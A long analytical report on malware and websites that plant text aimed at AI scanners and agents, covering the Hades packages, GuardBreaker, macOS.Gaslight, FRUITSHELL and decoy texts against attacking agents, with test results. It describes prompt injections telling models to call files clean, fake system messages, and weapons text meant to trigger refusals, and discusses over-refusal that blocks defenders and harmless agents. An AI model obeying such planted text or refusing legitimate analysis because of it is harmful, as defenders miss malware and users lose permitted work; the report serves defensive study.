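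The attackers wrote both texts for AI scanners. According to StepSecurity, which sells protection for software build systems, security companies increasingly use language models to inspect and summarise suspicious code. These scanners are meant to read hostile files, so a refusal does more damage than it would in an ordinary chat.

Weapons text also has an advantage over Anthropic's string, which worked only on Claude. Most developers train their models to decline requests for help with weapons, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model the scanner uses.

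### What the Hades packages stole

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public repositories, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker gets malicious code into a popular package and can then reach every computer that installs it. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* follows one family of these attacks from npm in September 2025 to PyPI in March 2026. Hades, a branch of this family, appeared on PyPI in June. According to SC Media, its name comes from references to Greek mythology in the GitHub repositories that receive the data it steals.

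Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* has the most detailed count of the packages (MCP is a standard for connecting language models to tools). The attackers published malicious versions of real packages that scientists use for graph learning and patient data. They also uploaded lookalikes with names a letter or two different from those of popular packages, and others advertised as tools for AI developers.

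Once it ran, the malware collected credentials from programmers' machines and from the servers that build and test software. It looked for access tokens for GitHub and several package repositories, cloud credentials, SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines), command histories and the configuration of AI programming tools. Socket considers build servers most at risk, because one stolen token could let the attackers publish more malicious packages. StepSecurity found code that automates this. With the right permissions, the malware could insert itself into the victim's own packages and publish them with valid proof of where they had been built.

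Late detection could also put the user's files at risk. StepSecurity describes a background service that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub had revoked the token, the service would delete the files.

Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages on PyPI, and then 23 more files. Its tracker listed 471 files for the wider campaign, 411 on npm and 60 on PyPI. Zscaler's comparison of the waves shows no text aimed at AI scanners before the June attack on PyPI, so probably no more than 60 files carried the comment. At least one of the 60 didn't, because it lacked the JavaScript file that contained the comment.

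### A comment that only a model reads

The PyPI packages used Python only to launch the malware, which was written in JavaScript. Depending on the version, a short piece of code ran either when a programmer started Python or when they loaded the package. It downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run the malware file, which had the comment at the top.

Bun skips comments, the notes programmers leave for each other in code, so the attackers could write anything in one without changing what the malware did. A language model receives the whole file as plain text, starting with the comment.

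Socket describes the comment as fake system instructions and content likely to trigger a model's usage policy. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, says the content was about nuclear and biological weapons. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* adds that the fake instructions included a claim that the model was running without safety rules. OSV, a public vulnerability database, also records weapons text in one of the other packages in its entry *Malicious code in embiggen (PyPI)* (2026), and says the text was meant to trigger refusals.

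According to Socket, the comment could cause the model in a badly built scanner to refuse or become confused about its task. The comment could also fill the context with irrelevant material, or lead the scanner to classify the file before it had reached the malware.

StepSecurity describes the text at the top of the file differently, as a prompt injection that instructs the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a safe report. Its account does not mention weapons.

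These aims conflict, since a model that refuses to read the file can't report it as clean. The attackers may have tried both in case one failed, which would fit Socket's mention of fake system instructions. Or the two companies may have examined different versions of the file. Zscaler lists two versions with different fingerprints, although StepSecurity describes the malware as identical across the packages.

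The request for a clean report works only if the model follows it, but weapons text can trigger a safety classifier whether or not the model follows the request. If the model follows it, the result is worse than a refusal, because the scanner's program receives what looks like a finished analysis and nothing prompts it to check further.

StepSecurity found that the malware also searched for the configuration files of 14 AI assistants and agents, and planted instructions or commands in them. A programmer who then opened the project with an assistant could start the malware again. This part of the attack worked only if the programmer's agent kept running, so the attackers did not want every AI agent to stop.

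### What the comment could not hide

Socket called the comment a practical trick against naive systems that rely on a language model first, and stressed that ordinary static detection, which examines a file without running it, still works. YARA rules search for known patterns, and entropy checks measure how random a file looks, which can reveal encrypted or compressed code. Other tools break the code down into its grammatical structure or undo the scrambling that hides its purpose. Socket says that rules based on the program's behaviour still work too, and like the static methods, they don't involve a model that could refuse.

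Some warning signs were visible without opening the file. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the attackers published six packages in under a minute, and that the company quarantined them all within half an hour. The attackers uploaded them with Bun, an odd choice for publishing Python code, and the company calls this an immediate red flag.

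A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether Socket's own AI scanner had got past the comment. The answer is not in Socket's report. The AI analysis it presents is of langchain-core-mcp, the package without the JavaScript file, so the scanned code did not contain the comment.

Socket, StepSecurity and Zscaler all explain how the text could mislead a scanner, but none of them names a scanner that it defeated. The Tom's Hardware headline says that scanners skip the malware, but the article itself says only that the text "might stop cursory checks".

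It is also unclear who wrote the comment. Zscaler links with high confidence the earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP. But on 12 May 2026 the group published the worm's source code and announced a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack built from it, so someone else could have made the June version. OSV still attributes the campaign to TeamPCP.

Zscaler lists the text aimed at AI scanners among the techniques that this release made public. But according to Zscaler's comparison, the text first appeared four weeks after the release. Other attackers would hardly need the source code anyway, since they can copy the idea from a news report.

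### GuardBreaker

ESET first described its finding on X, and Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reported it on 31 August. The script was written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, and one of its comments was a short request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and published a longer account in September.

As with Hades, the comment did nothing when the script ran. The script was written to download and install MATCHBOIL, a loader, which is a program that brings further malware onto a computer. ESET's *MATCHBOIL* (2026) describes it as a custom downloader written in C#. Only the group known as UAC-0099 uses it.

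UAC-0099 has been active since at least mid-2022, according to *UAC-0099 Is Now Hiding Malware Inside a Fake Notepad++ Plugin* (Paganini, 2026). ESET says the group typically targets the transport and energy sectors. Help Net Security adds that UAC-0099 has broken into networks and passed confirmed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. A scanner that missed UAC-0099's loader could therefore let in the first stage of a much more serious attack.

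Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had described the group's summer campaign in July. *New malware campaign exploiting “Notepad++” identified*, a notice from Azerbaijan's equivalent, describes how it worked. The victim clicked on an image in an email, which led to a ZIP archive on a file-hosting site. A malicious file disguised as a plugin for the text editor Notepad++ then loaded the malware. The campaign used a newer version of MATCHBOIL.

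The group also hindered analysis in other ways. Paganini reports that one loader sabotaged itself if somebody ran it without the correct arguments, as an analyst might. ESET found that in other recent attacks the group checked for IDA, which analysts use to take programs apart, and Wireshark, which they use to watch network traffic.

ESET concludes that UAC-0099 was allowing for an AI system among the target's defences, though it doesn't say that the target had one. This explanation of the comment is convincing because a request for help with a nuclear weapon has no use in a script that downloads software, and the group was already trying to frustrate the people and tools that might examine its code.

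The intent behind the comment is well supported, but nobody has shown a successful bypass. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports do not name any AI model or security product that GuardBreaker got past. Zorz's *What is MATCHBOIL?* (2026) reports that the malware has become harder to analyse and has reached a Ukrainian energy company, but this does not show that the comment helped it get there.

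ESET calls GuardBreaker a very simple attempt at prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model through the file it is analysing. ESET blames language models' inability to dependably separate the material they should examine from the instructions they should follow. GuardBreaker is an unusual injection because the attackers wanted the model to mistake the comment for a user's request and refuse it, rather than do what it asked.

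A model that recognised the comment as part of the file could continue scanning and might report the comment as suspicious, but a safety classifier that reacts to the comment's subject could still block the file. Depending on how the scanner is built, GuardBreaker could work either as an injection against the model or as a trigger for the classifier. ESET's account gives no success rate for either. The Hades comment, a large block that OSV describes as dangerous content, probably gave a classifier more to react to than GuardBreaker's one short request.

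ESET also mentions an npm package whose main file repeated a friendly phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to use up the scanning model's context window. The phrase is harmless, so it would not trigger a safety filter, but the model might never reach the malicious code.

### From a refusal to a missed detection

Suppose a company checks each new package before its programmers can install it. A program puts the package's JavaScript file into a prompt and asks a model whether the code is malicious. The file begins with the comment containing the weapons text, so the model declines to continue or a classifier blocks the request, and the program receives an apology or an empty reply.

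At this point the model has not flagged the file as malicious, so a program that blocks only flagged files lets it through. Zscaler describes this outcome as "No verdict, treated as a pass".

Zscaler's wording makes the outcome sound more automatic than it is. As the company also explains, the blind spot exists only in systems that treat a refusal, or a lack of findings, as clean. The scanner must also send the model the raw file with its comments, the model or its classifier must react to them, and every other check must miss the package. In the case of Hades, those checks could have picked up the odd upload, the hidden download of Bun or the large amount of scrambled code.

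The order of the checks may therefore matter as much as their number. In some systems, the model screens files first and passes only the suspicious ones to slower, more thorough tools. If the model refuses to analyse a file at that stage, the malware might never reach the tools that would have detected it. If the company instead ran its pattern rules on every file, regardless of the model's answer, a refusal would remove only one of several checks.

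An analyst who reads malware with an AI assistant is in a better position, because the analyst can see the refusal. The analyst loses time and may have to analyse the file without the assistant, but is unlikely to mistake the refusal for a clean result.

Zscaler and ESET both recommend further checks whenever a model fails to give a verdict. Zscaler also advises developers to keep a package's contents strictly separate from the scanner's instructions. That should help against the injection that StepSecurity found. It may do little against weapons text, since a classifier that reads the whole input will still find the text even if the developer has clearly labelled it as untrusted.

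Removing comments before the model reads a file would have worked against both the Hades comment and GuardBreaker. However, Clive Robinson, a reader replying to Schneier's post, pointed out that attackers can instead put text in code that never runs, or in variable names, which a computer treats only as labels but a model reads as words. A scanner can't remove all of that and still interpret the code.

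### The dispute over eager refusals

Neither group of attackers wanted a model's help with building a weapon, so a refusal would have protected nobody and could have kept a defender from finding malware. This supports the complaint that developers have made their models refuse too often, and that the refusals hinder the people who most need to read dangerous files.

Schneier, a well-known writer on security, helped spread the news of the Hades comment, but his post only introduces and quotes Socket's findings. In the comments beneath it, Robinson argued more broadly that people can always disguise a dangerous request to get it past a model's guardrails, the filters meant to stop such requests. He saw no reason why attackers could not also always find text that sets off the guardrails during analysis but does nothing when the program runs. He expected an arms race like the early one between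 viruses and antivirus software.

Robinson doesn't prove this, and "always" is a strong claim. But attackers do have an advantage. They can choose any subject that a filter covers, and they need only one that works, while a malware scanner has to read whatever they write. A broader filter gives them more subjects to choose from. Some of Anthropic's newer models also have a filter for cyber harm, so malicious code might trigger a refusal even without planted text.

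The security companies mostly blame the systems around the model. Socket writes of "weak pipelines", and ESET argues that no single language model should decide alone that code is safe. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president for artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security that AI "cannot be trusted blindly". He added that some other layers of defence may be cheaper, easier to build and more reliable than using complex models for every problem. On this view, a refusal is like a timeout: the check ends without a result, and a well-built system has to handle every such case.

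These companies have a commercial interest in the argument because they sell the kind of layered protection they recommend, but they are right about the missed detection. A refusal lets malware through only if the system accepts files the model hasn't read, and the system's owner can change that rule without waiting for a model developer. More permissive models would not fix such a system, because the file with the endlessly repeated phrase could get through without causing a refusal.

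But changing the rule still leaves the file unread. If a company sends every refused file to its analysts, an attacker can waste their time by adding weapons text to hundreds of harmless packages. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require human review and exploit the delay. Refusing too readily can therefore create needless work and delays even in a well-designed system, and fewer mistaken refusals would reduce both.

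Model developers can't simply exempt text inside files from their filters, because someone who wanted help with a weapon could put the question in a file and ask for an analysis. They could relax the filters for verified security companies. That would be easier to justify for malicious code, which those companies have to study, than for nuclear and biological weapons, which they normally don't. The attackers in both cases used text about such weapons, so a scanner with permission to read malware might still refuse their files.

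## Fake error messages in malware, and how often such text works

The comments in Hades and GuardBreaker could work only if a model refused, or its classifier blocked, text about weapons. Another piece of malware, which became public in the same month as Hades, contained fake error messages about full disks, expired tokens and low memory, which safety filters have no obvious reason to block. Its developers apparently wanted an AI system to conclude that its own session had failed and give up.

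Researchers have also begun to measure how often planted text misleads a model inspecting malware. The reports on Hades and GuardBreaker did not include such measurements.

### macOS.Gaslight

The malware, described in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), is a backdoor for Macs. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, chose the name because the text is meant to make an AI agent doubt its own session. The backdoor gives its operator a command line on the victim's Mac and can keep the computer awake. It also contains a Python script that collects browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The operator sends commands and receives stolen files through Telegram.

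On 22 May 2026 someone uploaded the macOS.Gaslight file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' scanners. In early June Apple added a rule for it to XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, but the rule recognises only that exact file. A month after the upload, the static scanners on VirusTotal still did not flag it. Socket had stressed that ordinary static detection could still catch Hades, but this was less true of macOS.Gaslight. A company that received a slightly altered copy in June might therefore have depended on its AI triage.

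The planted text is 3.5 kilobytes long and consists of 38 fake system messages of roughly 90 characters each. Besides the expired tokens and full disks, they report processes that the system killed for lack of memory and operations that failed repeatedly. Some warn of injection vulnerabilities or problems found by static analysis.

An AI triage tool may extract the readable text from a suspicious program and pass it to a model, with markers separating that text from the tool's own instructions. The macOS.Gaslight malware contains imitations of such markers, so a model could mistake the malware's fake error messages for real ones from the program that runs the model.

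### A model that believes the error

Weapons text causes a refusal because of its subject, whereas the messages in macOS.Gaslight give the model false information about its own work. Agents regularly receive genuine errors in tool results and should act on them. An agent whose access to a service has expired, for example, gains little by repeating the same request. A model that treated the 38 messages as genuine might therefore stop, or write a short report from the little it had read, while still trying to help the analyst.

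SentinelLABS calls the text a prompt injection, which is reasonable in the broad sense that outside text changes what the model does. But an error message doesn't have to give an instruction. It works if the model treats it as real, whereas a trigger string only has to be present and an injected instruction has to be followed. Training a model to ignore instructions in files may therefore give only partial protection, because the model still has to respond to real errors.

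Relaxing safety filters would not help much either. Even if a security company got permission to analyse files that contain weapons text, a fake "disk full" error could still stop an analysis. But the company can check this kind of claim, because the program that runs the agent can find out, without relying on the model, how much disk space is left and whether a token has expired.

Fake error messages overlap somewhat with ordinary refusals. SentinelLABS believes the attackers wanted the model to abort, shorten or refuse its analysis, and the invented security warnings might lead a cautious model to decline. Either way, the operator could be left with a file that has no verdict. After a fake error, though, the operator would probably first look for a fault in the scanner, much as Tom's operator first removed the wrong task from the Wikipedia agent.

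### The evidence for North Korea, and the missing test

SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Apple's XProtect detects the file under a rule from the Bonzai family, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korean attackers. A related sample also matches a second Apple rule that SentinelLABS links to North Korea. The attribution therefore depends on whether those earlier associations are correct. The fake messages are not part of the evidence.

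The researchers examined the program without running it. The sample lacked the settings the operator supplies at the start, including the encryption key and Telegram account credentials. SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on any model, and it does not name a triage tool whose markers the messages copy.

The program doesn't need 38 false reports about an AI tool's session to steal passwords, so they were still fairly clearly meant to make such tools give up. It is unknown whether any tool ever gave up because of them.

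SentinelLABS considers the number of messages new because earlier malware used a single block or header. One of its examples is the leaked code of the Shai-Hulud worm, which contained Anthropic's refusal string to stop Claude Code from analysing it. Anthropic eventually disabled that string for everyone, but no vendor can disable error messages in the same way.

### Filling the scanner's context

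The npm package that ESET mentioned repeats a friendly phrase tens of thousands of times, and seems to have relied on the length of this text to keep the model away from the malicious code. According to Socket, what appears to be the same package combines four methods: the repeated text, a prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety filters, and scrambled JavaScript. Socket writes in its summary that the package "tests" AI malware scanners, so it may have been an experiment.

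If the phrase took up five tokens, 40,000 copies would total 200,000 tokens, which is more than some models can read in one call. A scanner that sends the whole file may get an error from the API because the request is too long. If the scanner instead cuts the file to fit, the model may see only the friendly phrase and correctly report that it found nothing malicious.

The second result is worse for the defender because every part of the scanner worked as designed. The model gave an accurate answer about the wrong part of the file, without refusing, obeying an instruction or treating a fake error as real. A scanner that split the file into pieces and read them all would reach the malicious code, but it would first have to process all the repeated text before it.

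This method is easy to detect without a model, because repeated text compresses to a tiny fraction of its original size. A simple program could flag the file before the scanner uses any tokens on it. The package's other three methods would need separate checks.

### A comment that spread to nine other scripts

Ryan Fetterman of Talos, Cisco's security research group, follows four malware families in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026). The families, called FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE, all contain ordinary-language text meant to influence automated analysis. Talos collected 84 samples of them from January 2025 to July 2026.

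The first example was FRUITSHELL, a short script in PowerShell, a language for managing Windows computers. It connects the victim's machine to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on it. Two lines at the top, addressed to AI systems, state that the file does not need to be analysed and only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code to generate them.

The comment could help the attacker if a model reads that analysis is unnecessary and skips it, or if the model finishes the analysis but repeats the comment's false description. Like the Hades comment, it does not affect how the script runs.

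Over the next 15 months, Talos found exactly the same comment in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers. Fetterman says that none of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the attackers had added the comment to unrelated code. It appeared, for example, in ROZESHELL, which he describes as an advanced collection of scripts, so the idea evidently appealed to capable attackers as well as beginners.

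Several attackers have copied the comment, but that is poor evidence that it works. Copying it takes almost no effort and can't break the script. An attacker whose file gets past a company's defences also has no easy way to learn whether the comment helped, or whether the company used an AI scanner at all. The copying mainly shows that these attackers thought AI scanners were common enough to justify adding two lines of text.

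### What the tests found

Adding text like this is easier than finding out what it does. According to the notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of the Beers with Talos podcast, establishing whether any of the AI in malware works "takes rather more investigation" than putting it there.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype containing text that told an AI model to ignore its previous instructions. SentinelLABS credits the report as the first public description of such an attack on analysts' tools. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the text also told the model to report that the file contained no malware. Check Point tested the text on its own model and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The researchers thought the text was badly written.

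Talos had more success. The best methods it tested steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman says the technique is easy to add but works inconsistently.

The 35% figure is for the best methods, so the typical attempt presumably did worse. It also covers any outcome in the attacker's favour, which could be a false report that the file is safe rather than an abandoned analysis, and such a report helps the attacker at least as much. The figure therefore doesn't show that planted text stops an AI scanner about a third of the time. A scanner that uses another model or presents the sample differently could also have a very different failure rate.

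It also matters whether the failures are random. If a planted comment had a 35% chance of misleading a scanner in each independent analysis, three analyses would all fail only about 4% of the time, so repeating the analysis would be an easy defence. But a 35% average across several models could also mean that the text misleads some models every time and others never. Running a vulnerable model three times would then not help, but adding a different model might.

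If an attacker published ten packages, each with an independent 35% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one got through would be about 99%. The chance that all ten did would be about 1 in 36,000. Attackers who reuse the same comment take a risk, because an analyst who catches one package can search for the comment and find the others.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports a separate experiment that allows a comparison with and without planted text. Cloudflare's customers can host small programs, called Workers, on its network. Its researchers tested seven models on 100 Workers that they knew to be malicious or abusive. Some of the models were cheap and fast, and others were among the most capable available.

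A small number of planted comments reduced the most vulnerable model's detection rate from 90% of the programs to 67%. This raised the share it missed by 23 percentage points, from 10% to 33%. Cloudflare's 33% is not directly comparable with Talos's 35%, because it includes programs that the model would have missed anyway.

Adding more comments did not always help the attacker. When there were very many, some models treated the repetition as suspicious, and their detection rates moved back towards the original level. The 38 messages in macOS.Gaslight may therefore be no more effective than a few would have been, but this is uncertain because Cloudflare's experiment used comments in Workers, not false errors in a Mac program.

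Detection was worst when the comments made up only a tiny part of the file, falling to 53% across the models. A short false reassurance may look more natural in a large program. These files are also often long, and a model may have trouble finding the malicious part of a long file even without the comments. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to test each long file with and without the comments.

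These results show that some planted text misleads some models often enough to matter, so Check Point's failed example is not enough reason to dismiss the method. However, Talos and Cloudflare measured influence on the result of an analysis, so their figures don't show how often a false error would make an agent end its run.

### Whether defenders can always find the text

Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect text aimed at a model, because it must be plaintext, which anyone can read without decoding. ESET likewise notes that attackers leave this kind of text in plain view, though they often try to hide the rest of their code.

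The argument has a sound basis, because a model can react only to text that reaches it, and another program can inspect the same input. If an attacker scrambles the text so much that the model can't read it, the text won't affect the model.

The samples are weaker evidence than they may seem because of how Talos looks for them. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit Talos uses. CAIRN searches information that other systems have already recorded about suspicious files, such as extracted text, behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) and antivirus labels, without downloading or running the files itself. It has up to 24 filters for finding candidates, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

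This allows a quick search of a very large number of files, but the filter misses malware whose message does not appear in those records. The 84 samples are therefore probably a minimum for how much of this malware exists. They also can't show that attackers always leave their text readable, because they were found by searching for readable text.

An agent may also read text that isn't readable in the original file, because it can open an archive or decode a script. macOS.Gaslight, for instance, stored its Python script in encoded form. A search of the original program would miss any comments in that script, but an agent that decoded it would see them. Defenders would therefore need to check every tool result as well as the original file.

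Some text is even harder to search for. Riley Goodside hid a blocked name in an image, and ChatGPT could read the faint letters, but a search for the name in the file's text would have found nothing. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) concerns a related problem in skills, which are sets of instructions that people install to give an agent new abilities. A person who approves a skill may not notice everything the agent will read.

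Even when a scanner can read the text, it has to recognise the text's purpose. This is easy with FRUITSHELL, whose comment mentions AI by name. A false message about a full disk is harder to recognise because it need not mention AI, and many legitimate programs contain similar messages. The imitation markers in macOS.Gaslight are more distinctive, but another attacker could imitate a different tool. A filter that flagged every mention of AI would also flag harmless files, since many honest programmers now leave notes for AI assistants in their projects.

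Fetterman is therefore right that the model's input must contain something a defender can inspect. But "always detectable" is too strong if it means that a defender will recognise the text as an attack. SentinelLABS could read the messages in macOS.Gaslight and show them in a screenshot, but the static scanners on VirusTotal did not flag the file.

Detection also has to lead to action. Koi Security investigated an npm package that contained text meant to persuade AI scanners that it was safe. The package's other methods were familiar. Its name was similar to that of a real package, and its code ran on installation and stole data from the programmer's environment. It had reached about 17,000 downloads over two years. One version had already drawn a warning, but npm had not removed any version when Koi published its findings. The attacker had kept releasing updates, and programmers who installed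 version 1.2.1 got no warning.

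## Forbidden words planted by website operators

Like some malware authors, some website operators plant text to keep AI systems from reading what they write. They put it in their pages or in the code that their sites run in visitors' browsers. Security researchers have also proposed planting such text as a defence against AI agents that break into networks.

### The fingerprinting script

Fingerprinting lets a website recognise a browser without cookies, or tell a person from a bot. In one common method, a script makes the browser draw text and shapes, then reads the pixels, which vary slightly with the browser, operating system, graphics driver and hardware. A researcher who writes as veritas crawled 10,000 popular websites to collect these drawings, and describes the strangest find in *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (2026).

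One drawing looked like an album cover, so the researcher opened the script that had produced it. The code was scrambled in the usual way, except that some function names suggested they calculated lethal doses of poisons and medicines. The script also contained a long string of invisible characters, which decoded to fake system instructions. These claimed to suspend all safety rules and asked for guides to biological weapons, attacks on healthcare networks, tax evasion and illegal drugs. They also mentioned the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, a reference veritas thought was probably meant to stop Chinese models.

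Another part of the script runs only outside a browser, and only when a particular setting is on. It opens files that often hold passwords or access tokens, runs system commands, and writes more trigger text to temporary files. The researcher describes this code as seemingly malicious, but it may be bait for AI tools, because it does nothing with the contents of the files and tries to download a program from a private network address that can't be reached over the public internet. A classifier that looks for cyber harm might react to it anyway.

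Removing comments would have left all of this in place. The script hid text in names and in code that never runs, the other two hiding places Clive Robinson had predicted.

The script came from a domain that contains the name Servicepipe. CNews' *Servicepipe выпускает Digital Fraud Protection* (2026) describes Servicepipe as a Russian developer of software that analyses and filters unwanted traffic, and says its laboratory has studied persistent device identifiers. The company is therefore the likely operator of the script. It would have an ordinary commercial motive, because people who run bots could fake the right answers if they knew what the script measured. But CNews does not mention the script, and the domain doesn't show who wrote the planted text or whether the operators of the websites that loaded the script knew about it.

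### One try per model

The researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to unscramble the script and explained that the script's misleading names seemed intended to prevent this. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research. An attempt with an option called Daybreak Blue was also blocked. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, complied with the same prompt.

This shows that Astra can refuse the file even when the user explains the trick, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. A model that refused only one time in twenty could have refused this time by chance. If both models refused half the time, these three results would still occur together one time in eight.

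The test also had no control, as far as veritas reports. Astra might have refused to unscramble the script even without the planted text. The reason it gave suggests that the biological material caused the refusal, but doesn't show whether the function names or the hidden passage did so.

It is also unclear whether a classifier or the model itself refused. If the model refused, it may have discounted the explanation because a person with a harmful request could also describe the alarming parts as decoys.

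The planted text delayed this researcher by a few minutes. Switching to a second model solved the problem, and the article now shows what the script contains. An automated scanner that relies on one model would not investigate why the model stopped, so the text could be better at keeping the script out of a large survey than at hiding it from a determined person.

### A test string on every page

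Kyle Kingsbury added Anthropic's test string, since disabled, to his blog Aphyr, hoping to reduce the AI-generated spam he received. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat stopped with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it.

Kingsbury found that Claude ignored the string in most places on a page and reacted only when it had a certain kind of formatting. A reader who had tried the string on his own websites without success learned from the post that placement might be the reason. Kingsbury didn't test why placement matters. One guess is that the software that converts a web page into text for the model drops some parts and slightly alters others, so a filter that looks for the exact string misses it.

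Caching also hid the effect. Claude often said it was downloading a page when it was using a stored copy, so a test could seem to fail because that copy predated the string. Kingsbury expected the string to take a few days to reach Claude. An owner who later removed it would presumably have faced a similar delay.

It is doubtful that the string reduced Kingsbury's spam, and he does not report whether the spam declined. The string could stop a spammer who used Claude to read a post before writing a comment, but not one who used another company's model or never read the blog. It would also have stopped an ordinary reader who asked Claude to summarise a post.

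One of Kingsbury's readers, Tim McCormack, asked whether the string would keep Claude from working with his code repositories. Kingsbury thought it would and was inclined to try it himself. Another reader complained that publicising the trick would lead someone to write a tool that removed the string. Kingsbury replied that anyone who wanted it kept secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of the documentation. A third reader expected Anthropic to do that within about two days.

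### Planted text against intruders

Researchers have tested planted text more thoroughly against agents that attack computer networks. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system that sets up decoys and uses prompt injections to mislead an attacking agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed 15 techniques to hide valuable files from such agents, detect them, or trap them.

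One of the 15 techniques is to set off a model's safeguards. The researchers observed that a forbidden question in a login message could make an agent abandon its attack. More subtly, an ordinary-looking note forbidding security tests on the machine led a model to conclude that it had no permission to continue. Other techniques keep the agent busy. In one test, an agent listed more than 2,000 files, and the long list made every later step about 60 times slower.

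Ayzenshteyn and colleagues protected all 11 of their test machines with these methods. The machines came from capture-the-flag contests. Most of the techniques rely on false information, such as invented version numbers, so the result does not show how well refusals would work alone. The researchers assumed that no person would step in when an agent got stuck, because an attacker who needs people to supervise each run loses the advantage of speed. They developed the texts on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

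Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, tested refusals on newer models. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. The agents started with limited access and had instructions to explore the account and cause as much impact as possible without destroying anything. In some runs, the researchers added one decoy secret that contained a short forbidden text and raised an alarm when read.

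Over 152 runs with five models, the share in which an agent gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%, and the share in which it completed any of the ten routes fell from 91% to 15%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, administrator access fell from 93% to zero. If the company divided its runs evenly, it tested each model about 15 times in each condition, and zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

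Tracebit compared the decoy with no decoy, rather than with one containing harmless text, so some of the effect could have come from the distraction of an extra secret, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. The company has a product to sell, and it had already selected texts that worked well in a smaller simulation. It says most texts that cause a refusal in a short prompt fail during a real attack, when tens of thousands of other tokens surround them.

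In Tracebit's tests, text about biology stopped Opus 4.8 even though it was exempt from Anthropic's restrictions on cyber work, so a file like the one in Hades may stop even a scanner that is permitted to read malware. Politically sensitive text in Chinese stopped Chinese models, including GLM 5.2, whose rate of gaining administrator access fell from 64% to 6%. Tracebit reached these models through Chinese providers, whose own filters may have done the blocking. If so, that could explain why GLM-5.3 read the fingerprinting script without trouble, though the invisible characters or chance could also explain it.

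In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the method seems to work, but only against agents with guardrails, and expected more attackers to use local models without guardrails. One of his readers thought attackers would notice the stopped runs in their logs and filter out the text. Tracebit had not yet tested uncensored models and concedes that attackers will adapt. But its alarm does not depend on a refusal, and it went off in every run in which an agent completed a route.

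### What happens to harmless agents

Planted text is harder to use on a public website than in a private cloud account, because most of the agents that visit the website may be harmless. Lee, Kim and Park (2025) measured the text's effect on both harmful and harmless agents in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, which they have since revised to cover newer models. In their test, KillBench, agents with harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, browse websites that contain text meant to stop them.

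The AutoGuard paper compared four texts: a handwritten instruction to stop, a legal notice that cited real computer-misuse laws, a string of characters that a program had optimised to cause refusals, and a text produced by AutoGuard. In AutoGuard, one model proposes texts, another judges whether they stopped an agent, and a search picks the text that works best across many agents. AutoGuard favours texts that lead the agent's model to decide for itself that its task is illegitimate.

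Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the planted text, so the researchers exclude those runs from the success rate. If an agent refuses 20 of 100 tasks on its own and stops at the text in 40 others, the success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. AutoGuard averaged 47% and the handwritten instruction 46%, while the legal notice reached 23% and the optimised string 4%. AutoGuard's best result was 98%, for an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images.

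Schneier's objection holds for text that relies on the model refusing, but less well for these texts. AutoGuard stopped an uncensored model in 39% of runs and the handwritten instruction stopped it in 36%, while the legal notice almost never did. Attackers did better by telling their agents in advance to ignore such text, which reduced AutoGuard's average to 16%.

Lee and colleagues then gave 250 harmless tasks on websites with the same texts to an agent running on GPT-5.2. The figures below for harmful tasks are also for GPT-5.2, but they are shares of all runs, including those the model refused on its own.

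| Text on the website | Harmful runs that stopped on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Handwritten instruction | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal notice | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

The legal notice stopped about a third of the harmful runs and almost all of the harmless work. Agents that respect the law are the most likely to obey such a notice, so it mainly stops agents that would have done no harm. Even AutoGuard, the most selective of the effective texts, reduced the harmless agent's successes by almost three quarters.

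The researchers ran each combination only once and made sure that every agent that had not already refused would read the text. On a real website, some agents would never open the page containing the text, and others would use software that discards it, so both the benefits and the harm would probably be smaller.

### Whether owners may do this

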